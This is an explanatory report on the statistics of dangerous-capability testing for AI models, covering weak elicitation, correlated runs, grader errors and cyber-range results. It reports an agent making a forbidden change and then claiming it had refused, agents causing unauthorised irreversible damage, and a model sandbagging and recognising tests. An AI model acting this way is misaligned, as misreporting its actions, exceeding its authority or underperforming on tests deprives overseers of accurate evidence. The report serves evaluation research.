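The sequential Holm procedure keeps its error limits however the streams depend on one another, but Bartroff and Song's threshold formulas assume that trials within a stream are independent and share a single success rate. The limits also apply only to the success rate in the tester's trials. If the tools are weak, the grader makes mistakes or the model holds back, that rate can be far below what an attacker would achieve, and the tester may miss a dangerous capability even though every calculation is correct.

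### Weak tools

Suppose an attacker with good tools could make a model succeed in 20% of cyberattack trials, which is the dangerous rate p1 in the invented battery of five. The tester has poorer tools and measures a lower rate. The table gives Wald's approximation of how often the stream clears at the battery's first thresholds, with α = 20% and β = 1%.

| Rate the tester's tools bring out | Chance of clearing | Average trials |
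|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 23 |
| 15% | 4% | 46 |
| 10% | 49% | 89 |
| 5% | 96% | 62 |

Halving the rate to 10% raises the chance of a miss from 0.2% to about 49%, and overshoot adds a few percentage points. The theorem still holds because 10% lies between the acceptable and dangerous rates, where neither verdict counts as an error.

More trials don't solve the problem. If the tester tightens the familywise miss limit from 1% to 0.01%, the average length of a stream at 10% grows from 89 trials to 166, but the test still clears the stream 42% of the time. If the tester instead tightens the false-alarm limit to 1%, the chance of clearing rises to 70%. Lengthening a fixed-length test also makes it worse, because the extra trials measure the wrong rate more precisely. A single 5% test that presumes danger clears a stream at 10% in 62% of cases after 50 trials and in 88% after 100.

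The amount of computing a tester allows can make a difference this large. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave AI models much larger budgets of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. On a set of research-level mathematics problems, raising the usual budget tenfold, to 10 million tokens per attempt, raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On a software engineering test that already had a generous budget, nearly doubling it added only 0.3 points.

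The cyberattack results are the most relevant. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 hacking puzzles were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On a simulated 32-step network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Newer models usually gained more from large token budgets, so a budget that was adequate for one generation may understate the capability of the next.

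Testers may also measure too low a success rate if they don't tell a model whether its answers are right, since cyberattackers often have that kind of feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on a test of expert knowledge, success rose by 25 points if the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points if they didn't.

A model that reaches the budget limit on a task may have failed for another reason. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed in one benchmark, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. The tester has to try several budgets to find out whether the score has levelled off, and even if it has, another tool might raise it.

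*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) asks developers to publish the elicitation conditions along with each result. Without them, *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a capability claim describes only a testing configuration. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an "upper bound". The result can be an upper bound across the model's effort settings, but other people may still elicit more capability with better tools.

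### Faults that affect every stream

The evaluations in a battery often share tools and settings, so one fault can lower every measured rate at once. If all five capabilities are dangerous and weak tools halve each rate from 20% to 10%, a tester who keeps the first thresholds throughout misses at least one capability about 97% of the time. This assumes the streams are otherwise independent.

Even the rule of releasing a model only when every capability clears can fail under a worse fault. That rule normally stops almost every model that is dangerous in all five fields, but if a fault lowers every measured rate to 5%, each capability clears about 96% of the time and all five clear about 82%.

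OpenAI published its system card for Astra on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it corrected the model's scores on a medical benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. The benchmark does not measure a dangerous capability, but a similar mistake in a shared testing system could affect several benchmarks that do.

The chance that the tests fail completely also limits how strongly a clean result can support safety. Let π be the probability that the tests bring out nothing from a dangerous model. Such a model then produces a clean result with probability at least π, however many trials the tester runs. A safe model produces one with probability at most 1, so the likelihood ratio in favor of safety cannot exceed 1/π.

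If π, the chance that the tests fail completely, is 5%, the limit on the evidence is 20 to 1. The battery's first clearing threshold nominally represents evidence of 480 to 1, but the tester can take that figure literally only if they believe the chance of complete failure is below about 0.2%. With π at 5%, the familywise miss rate could also be as high as 6%, which is the 1% that the procedure allows plus the 5% chance that the tests fail.

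### Repeated runs on a few tasks

Testers often run a model several times on each task. These runs are usually correlated, because a model that succeeds once on an easy task will probably succeed again. Kaur recommends correcting for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. If each run has variance σ², the total of m independent runs has variance mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs, so the variance becomes mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The design effect is the ratio of the two.

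With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. A hundred runs spread over ten tasks therefore give about as much information as 53 independent trials.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent trials at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 53 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 |

Repeating ten tasks at this correlation never gives more information than 100 independent trials would, however many runs the tester does. More runs make the estimated success rate on those ten tasks more precise, but the tester needs new tasks to learn how the model does on others of the same kind. A tester with a fixed number of runs should normally use as many different tasks as possible.

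Correlation can also push the sequential procedure's error rate above its guaranteed limit. Suppose the average success rate is 20%, but tasks differ enough in difficulty to give ρ = 0.1. The tester runs each task ten times and checks the score before moving on to another. By Wald's approximation, the tester wrongly clears the stream about 2% of the time, ten times the guaranteed limit.

The design effect is only an approximation. Forty runs on four tasks would all fail about 0.01% of the time if the runs were independent. Adjusting for the design effect makes them equivalent to 21 independent runs, which would all fail about 0.9% of the time. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task, puts the probability at 0.23%. Kaur prefers such models when clustering is substantial.

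Reports don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but each case was a prompt rather than a single response. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts lead to at least one harmful response, but not how often responses are harmful.

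The same confusion is more serious in red-teaming, where a whole campaign counts as one trial because the expert chooses each prompt in response to the last answer. One failed trial lowers the battery's score by 0.17, but a tester who counted a hundred failed prompts separately would lower it by 17.2, far more than the 6.17 needed to clear a capability. To run a second independent trial, the team has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

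### What one clean run can miss

Testers need repeated runs when a model's behaviour is intermittent. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often a single audit of an AI agent would miss damage that the agent sometimes causes. The agents worked in simulated customer-service and IT systems, where a mistake could delete records or make unapproved changes. In one task, the agent had to wait for a board's approval before making a change.

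Khurdi tested nine models on 20 tasks in 2,128 runs. Most tasks had 8 or 16 runs per model, and some models did the approval task 32 times. Each run began with a fresh copy of the database. Afterwards a program compared the database with its starting state and counted irreversible changes outside the agent's authority as damage.

No model caused damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 runs in 16. Among the 13 model-task pairs that produced damage in the development phase, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. In a second phase, with models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation, the average was 57.5%. Khurdi reports the second result as underpowered because it rests on five pairs, fewer than the minimum of eight set in advance.

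The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs on the approval task and in no other task. At that rate, a single run has an 84% chance of showing no damage, and an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

These percentages don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce intermittent damage, and chose them using the same models that gave the 80% figure. The study also measures damage rather than dangerous capability, and an agent that changes a record without permission hasn't shown that it could carry out a cyberattack. But the same arithmetic applies to a capability that a model shows in only some attempts.

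In the study, the correlation between runs, ρ, was 0.21 across 100 model-task pairs from the later phases, which gives a design effect of 2.9 for ten runs. Khurdi notes that trial scores in another benchmark of AI agents had a correlation of 0.48, which would give a design effect of 5.3. But Khurdi detected no correlation among the 13 damaging pairs from the development phase. A tester has to estimate ρ for the battery being used, since a figure from other tasks could be far off.

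### Grading errors

A faulty grader changes the measured rate even when the elicitation is good. If the grader overlooks a fraction f of real successes and wrongly passes a fraction g of failures, a model with true rate p appears to succeed at the rate

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

A grader that overlooks half of all successes makes a true rate of 20% look like 10%, so the tester clears the capability about 49% of the time, as with weak tools. Passing failures by mistake also matters when p is low, because failures then greatly outnumber successes. If the grader wrongly passes one failure in twenty, a model at the acceptable rate of 5% appears to succeed 9.75% of the time. The tester then flags the model in about 47% of cases, compared with 4% for a perfect grader.

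Khurdi found that in 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but said it had refused. A grader who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. This behaviour was largely confined to that model, but the simulated system's own checker had a broader weakness. It examined only the parts of the database that the task mentioned, so it passed 21 of 58 damaging runs on this task as successes.

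A procedure with fixed values of p0 and p1 needs absolute measurements, which an AI grader may get wrong. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks and compared an AI judge with three human experts. On a 100-point scale, the judge rated the models' resistance to harmful requests 23.8 points higher than the experts did, which makes the models look safer. It also rated the usefulness of their harmful answers 18.4 points higher, which makes them look more dangerous. The judge mostly ranked the answers in the same order as the experts, so Jin and colleagues use it to compare models but not to measure absolute risk.

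If experts regrade a random sample of trials, the tester can estimate f and g and convert p0 and p1 to the rates that the faulty grader would report. The sample should include both apparent failures and apparent successes, because each reveals only one of the two errors. The conversion assumes that the grader errs equally often on every kind of task.

### Refusals that look like inability

A model that refuses a task is scored as failing it, but someone who bypasses its safety training may still get the answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, compared models from 2024 on chemistry. They used harmless-looking multiple-choice questions to estimate what each model knew, and 39 openly dangerous questions to see how often it complied.

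OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with only 10% to 15% of the dangerous questions, but o1 answered more than 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Gemini about 45%. A tester who looked only at compliance would have treated the two as about equally harmless. Bowen and colleagues therefore want companies to test each model with and without its safeguards.

The safeguards may also sit outside the model. Jin and colleagues found that filters on the companies' servers silently blocked up to 78.6% of responses in one part of their test. A tester who counted blocked responses as failures would measure the filter rather than what the model could do if someone stole its weights.

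OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as successes protects against missed capabilities but can cause false alarms. A model that can do 1% of the tasks and refuses another 30% would score 31%, so the tester would almost certainly flag it. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests this adjustment probably explains the few large increases in Astra's biology scores.

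It is better to test a version that seldom refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, some of them on a "railfree" variant of the model. When SecureBio tested another OpenAI model on 322 practical virology questions, it reported a score of 52% and no refusals, so readers could see that refusals had not lowered the score. Versions that seldom refuse also create a risk, because anyone who steals one gets a model without its safeguards.

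### Models that recognise a test

A model may also underperform deliberately when it recognises a test. Astra could do this unnoticed when OpenAI pushed it to, but that result doesn't show how often it would do so unprompted.

Astra often recognises tests. According to Transformer, an AI news publication, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessor's did. Transformer also reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this made Apollo's tests less useful. A model that recognises a test may still do its best, but the tester can no longer assume that it behaves the same way elsewhere.

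Kaur points out that if a model recognises the test and adopts one strategy throughout, more trials can't reveal more than that one choice does. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of recognising the test and failing every trial, even a million failed trials would favour the absence of the capability by a likelihood ratio of at most 3.3 to 1. The same choice could also affect every stream in the battery.

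Some researchers have proposed training models on the tested tasks to make them show their full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people already have examples of success, such as known software flaws. Evaluators can't rely on it for abilities beyond what people know how to demonstrate.

### Partial remedies

Kaur uses the term "positive control" for a reference model that has the capability. A short series of campaigns against a positive control gives only a rough estimate of the procedure's success rate. After ten successes in ten campaigns, for example, evaluators can be 95% confident only that the rate is above 74%. At 74%, two independent campaigns against a new model with the same capability would both fail about 7% of the time, compared with 1% if the rate were 90%.

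The procedure must also succeed less often on models that lack the capability. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign is 9 times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely. Testers therefore need some control models that have the capability and some that lack it.

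A positive control can still give false reassurance. If the control is an older model, it may need a smaller token budget than the new one, so a test setup that works for the control may be inadequate for its successor. If the control doesn't detect that it is being tested, its results can't show how a model that does would behave. And if the new model may be the first to have a capability, there may be no suitable control.

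A second elicitation team can catch some of what the first misses. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of failing to bring out a capability that is present. If the failures are independent, both teams miss it 9% of the time. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the teams use similar tools or face the same refusals, both miss it about 20% of the time. The developer should clear the capability only if both teams clear it, although this rule produces more false alarms because either team can cause one.

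The tester can also lower the dangerous rate, p1, to allow for weak tools. If an attacker might achieve twice the measured rate, a true rate of 20% could appear as 10%, so the tester should set p1 at 10%. With p0 still at 5%, a stream at p0 then needs about 347 trials on average, up from about 62.

This works only if the tester can put a limit on how much better the attackers' tools are. New tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 5% to 71%, about a fourteenfold increase. To allow for an increase that large, the tester would have to lower p1 from 20% to about 1.4%. That is below p0, the acceptable rate of 5%, so p0 would have to fall as well.

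Other remedies don't depend on test scores. Trials with human volunteers can show whether a model helps people do something they couldn't do without it, and researchers can study the model's internal workings for signs of a capability. Kaur notes that neither kind of evidence has yet received comparable statistical treatment. Because their error rates are unknown, they can change a developer's view of the risk but can't support the procedure's limit on misses.

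Khurdi wants safeguards to check an agent's actions on every run, just before the agent makes a change. Developers can't enforce such checks once they have published the weights, so *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that they do elicitation testing before publishing them.

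## How do developers decide today, and what would adopting the procedure take?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide in advance which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. They describe those capabilities in words, and their experts judge whether a model's results match the description. To adopt the sequential Holm procedure, someone would have to turn each description into two success rates and set two error limits for the whole battery.

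OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability leaves a lot to judgement. A model qualifies if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so before choosing the dangerous rate, p1, a tester would have to decide whether a model that breaks in once in a hundred attempts qualifies.

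OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) partly defines a battery by separating the evaluations OpenAI used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". Only the first group would need to share the error limits, provided OpenAI sorts the evaluations before seeing the results. Otherwise it could move an unwelcome result into the second group. OpenAI also uses several evaluations for one capability, whereas the procedure takes one stream for each. If three biology tests each had a 4% false-alarm rate and any of them could trigger a flag, the false-alarm rate for biology could be as high as 12%.

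People make the final decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and the company's leaders decide. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided. These people can account for weak elicitation or a faulty grader, which the procedure can't, but nobody knows how often their decisions are wrong.

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and adds an early warning by setting an alert threshold below each one, so that a model triggers the alert before it becomes dangerous. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a cyber level, but Google judged that it had not reached the level itself. The alert threshold partly serves the same purpose as a lowered p1, because it leaves room for better elicitation and for the next version of the model. How much room it leaves depends on how far the measured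 score could rise, and the distance between the two thresholds is again set by judgement.

### When a company can't rule a capability out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, known as AI Safety Level 3. It had not established that the model needed them, but said it could not clearly rule out the risk as it had for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's announcement about Astra in August 2026 followed the same pattern for cyberattacks.

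These decisions resemble tests that use the reversed null hypothesis, since an inconclusive result led to a flag. But the companies did not publish a success rate they were trying to rule out, or a limit on the chance of ruling it out wrongly. Two careful reviewers of the same results could therefore disagree about whether the company had ruled the capability out.

Another difference is that a true reversed null presumes danger from the first trial, for every model. OpenAI began to presume it for Astra only after preliminary evaluations showed strong performance, and it had rated earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. If a company presumes danger only after a model does well, the early tests can miss a capability before the stricter standard applies.

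Suppose a tester runs ten trials and presumes danger only if the model succeeds at least once. A model with a true success rate of 20% fails all ten trials 11% of the time, and is then never given the stricter test. The overall miss rate is therefore at least 11%, however small β is in the second stage. If the tester requires three successes before presuming danger, the minimum rises to 68%. The FDA avoided this problem with diabetes drugs by applying its rule even to drugs whose trials had shown no sign of harm.

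A flag can change a release substantially. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also restricts help further for accounts it considers high-risk. These safeguards are specific to one capability, so misses across the battery add up. OpenAI also describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company uses it internally. That is a single decision about the whole model, and it needs no correction for misses if the model must pass every test.

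### Twelve successes and an unstated number of failures

A result that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 1 December 2026 shows how differently successes and failures count. AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

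*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed. An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that Sol failed every attempt but doesn't give the number of attempts, so the table shows three possible totals. The bounds are one-sided and assume independent runs. The scores use the invented battery's rates, p0 = 5% and p1 = 20%.

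| Model | Successes | True rate, with 95% confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | at least 78% | 16.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | at least 76% | 15.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, counting the broken run as a failure | 11 of 12 | at least 66% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if it had 5 runs | 0 of 5 | at most 45% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if it had 10 runs | 0 of 10 | at most 26% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if it had 12 runs | 0 of 12 | at most 22% | −2.1 |

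With the battery's limits of α = 20% and β = 1%, the first flag requires a score of 3.22, which three successes in a row reach. The tester could have flagged GPT-6.2 Astra after its third run and saved nine runs, or about $1,500 at the median cost of $168 per run. The extra runs did help estimate the success rate, because three successes would have shown only that it was at least 37%.

Clearing Sol would take 36 failures in a row, because the first clearing threshold is −6.17. Ten failures are only about 5.6 times as likely at the acceptable rate as at the dangerous one, and the threshold corresponds to a ratio of 480. Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so even 36 failures would clear it only for the setup AISI used.

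Yet even if Sol had very few attempts, AISI can be confident that Astra is better at this task without knowing whether Sol's true success rate is negligible or 20%. Suppose Sol had three attempts. If both models were equally capable and the 15 runs were independent, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's is one in 455.

Astra's success also helps interpret Sol's failures. AISI had not planted a route into the network, so if it had tested only Sol, the failures might have meant that there was no way in. Astra's success showed that there was one. Astra can now serve as a positive control for Zero Energy. A model as capable as Astra, with a success rate of at least 78%, would fail both of two independent runs no more than 5% of the time. Two failures would then be good evidence that a new model is less capable than Astra, but almost no evidence about whether it succeeds 20% of the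 time.

Ten runs can settle little when the results are mixed. On its earlier range, AISI averaged each model's results over ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview completed the range in three of its ten runs, and a newer version completed it in six. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least that much better about 18% of the time. Published counts also differ for GPT-5.5, which completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The figures may come from different rounds of testing, which is one reason to publish counts with dates and model versions.

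### What one network can represent

All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs attacked the same network, Zero Energy. They show that the model can reliably break into that network, but OpenAI's threshold concerns hardened targets in general. If runs on the same network have a correlation of 0.5, twelve of them provide about as much evidence about such targets as two independent trials on different networks. That would be just short of what the procedure requires for a flag.

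A flag is still reasonable, because OpenAI's second criterion is whether the model can carry out a new attack on a hardened target, and Astra did. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers the results support for OpenAI's Critical rating. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advised on the range, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. When setting p1, a tester has to choose between whether a model can do something at all, as in AISI's claim, and how often it can, as in the Centre's.

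The conditions also affect which attacker the result represents. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The measured rate is therefore closer to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. No security team was watching, so the runs couldn't show whether the models would have escaped notice. AISI plans to test the next version of the range with one starting point outside the network and one inside. In a battery these would be two streams, and each could have its own p1.

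*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, had reached a more reassuring conclusion. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Both this finding and AISI's can be correct, because the two testers used different targets and AISI's error made its own easier. But a developer who had used Irregular's result to rule out attacks on hardened systems would have had to reverse that decision after AISI's. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of tasks that involved evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%. The large improvement in breaking in apparently did not come with a similar improvement in staying hidden, which is a reason to give the two skills separate streams.

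### What do reporting standards and laws require?

Readers can do calculations like these only if testers publish the counts. STREAM, a standard that researchers published in 2025 for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, covers much of what readers need. Under the standard, developers should report how many items they tested, which version of the model they used, whether its safeguards were active, how they elicited its abilities and how they graded the answers. They should also report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and, where relevant, a human baseline, and explain what results would have changed their conclusion.

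That last item is close to a requirement to state a decision rule. If a developer explains that a score above 60% would have led to a flag, a reader can calculate how often the test would miss a model with a true rate of 70%. The miss rate is about 23% with 20 questions and about 2% with 100. STREAM is a disclosure standard, though, so a developer can follow it and still use a test with a high miss rate.

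The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply, asks for scientific rigour, including valid and reproducible results. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold. Neither the two laws nor the code sets a minimum statistical power or a maximum miss rate.

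Official testers already report uncertainty. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of a Chinese model, gives 95% confidence intervals for success rates on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A tester could clear a capability when the whole interval lies below p1, with a 2.5% chance of a miss if the true rate is p1. Across five capabilities, the chance of at least one miss could reach 12.5%. Because testers already report intervals, setting a limit on this familywise chance would take little new data, but someone would have to choose p1 and decide which verdicts the limit should cover together.

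### What has to be fixed before the first trial?

Most of the work of adopting the procedure comes before testing. The plan proposed below is for a battery in which each flag triggers its own safeguards.

1. List the capabilities and the safeguards that each flag will trigger. Choose which evaluation decides each verdict, and label the rest as informational.
2. Define a trial. For a cyberattack stream, it might be one attempt at a task drawn at random from a large pool, with a fresh copy of the network and no memory of earlier attempts.
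3. Set p0 and p1 for each capability, together with the attacker's assumed starting point. Specialists in the relevant weapon or system should explain why a success rate of p1 would matter.
4. Set β according to the harm from a miss, and then α according to how many flags people can investigate.
5. Fix the model version, tools, prompts, reasoning effort and token budget. Use a version that seldom refuses.
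6. Run the same setup on a model known to have the capability. If that model does worse than the plan requires, repair the setup before testing the new one.
7. Fix the largest number of trials for each stream. Give undecided capabilities the same safeguards as flagged ones, and don't restart a stream because of its result.
8. Publish the plan, the successes and failures in order, the trial at which each stream stopped and every departure from the plan.

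The plan also needs a rule for broken runs, such as GPT-6 Astra's twelfth. Leaving them out doesn't bias the result if the faults are unrelated to how well the model is doing. But longer runs have more time to hit a fault, and runs that would have failed may be longer, so leaving out broken runs can make a model look more capable. If a fault is more likely when the model is about to succeed, perhaps because a successful attack crashes the network, leaving them out can hide the capability. Someone who doesn't know the result should decide whether a run broke, and the tester should report the run either way.

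Long tasks also make early stopping less useful. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, so twelve runs of that length, run one after another, would take nearly eight days. Constantin reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, which means many of the runs must have overlapped. Deciding after each trial whether to stop saves little if the other eleven are already under way.

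A tester can run trials in batches under the procedure, but the order of counting matters. A successful run can end as soon as the model breaks in, while a failed one may continue until its budget runs out. Suppose a tester starts 36 runs at once and counts each as it finishes, so that all the successes come first. A model with the acceptable success rate of 5% would then be wrongly flagged about 27% of the time, because that is how often it has at least three successes in 36 runs. The battery allows only a 4% chance of a false flag for a single stream. The tester can prevent this by numbering the runs beforehand and counting them in that order, even if that means waiting for a slow run.

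Batch size also determines how long it takes to clear a capability. If failed runs lasted 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, 36 runs in a row would take 64 days, while three batches of twelve simultaneous runs would take a little over five. At that model's median cost of $429 a run, the 36 runs would cost about $15,400. A tester's ability to clear a capability before release may therefore depend more on how many copies of the network can run at once than on the cost of the model.

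The schedule also has to allow for changes to the model. SecureBio received updated configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra on 6 November, a week before its final report. An early variant, tested with the external filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. The variants shared the same underlying model, so a tester measuring capability on a version without safeguards could have continued the same streams. Tests of the safeguards have to start again whenever the safeguards change, and the whole battery has to start again if the developer retrains the model in a way that could change its abilities.

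Testers could try the procedure before relying on it. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests introducing its early-stopping tool in three stages: evaluators apply it to finished evaluations, then have it report when it would have stopped during a full run, and only then let it end tests. Testers could use the same approach to measure how many trials sequential Holm saves on real batteries, but they would need control models with known abilities to establish its miss rate.

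### Which evaluations suit the procedure?

Short automated tasks suit the procedure best, because a tester can run many of them, reset them and grade them the same way each time. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks. On the expert-level ones, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to dig.watch. With p1 at 20%, models this strong would trigger a flag within a handful of trials. But a flag would mean little unless success on those tasks predicts harm, and the suite could flag every new model from then on.

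The tasks therefore have to keep getting harder, and hard tasks take a long time to build. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. With only one such network, a tester has no large pool from which to draw trials at random. For tasks of this kind, the procedure can limit errors about a particular range, but experts still have to judge what the results on that range imply about real networks.

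Human uplift studies fit the procedure less well. They test whether a model helps people do something dangerous by comparing people who have access to it with people who don't. Each participant counts as one trial and may need weeks. Suppose 5% of people succeed without the model and the study has to detect an increase to 20%. Ordinary error rates of 5% for false alarms and 20% for misses require about 57 people in each group. The limits for one stream in the battery, 4% and 0.2%, require about 200 in each group. Bartroff and Song's method can handle a comparison of two success rates, but stopping early saves little if all the participants start together. A developer could keep such a study outside the battery and use it to decide whether p1 was sensible.

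Expert red-teaming can sometimes work with the procedure, even though a developer may have time for only a few campaigns. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so each failed campaign lowers the score by 2.2, and three failures are enough to reach the first clearing threshold. If the tester replaces the 90% with 74%, the lower bound after ten successes in ten campaigns, clearing takes five failures. The main obstacle is finding reference models to establish those rates.

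Some biological tests don't produce successes and failures. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics and calls it exploratory. A tester could turn the estimates into a stream by setting a level of accuracy that counts as dangerous, but nobody has shown what level would help someone make a weapon. Until someone does, Bio-Probe's result belongs with the informational assessments.
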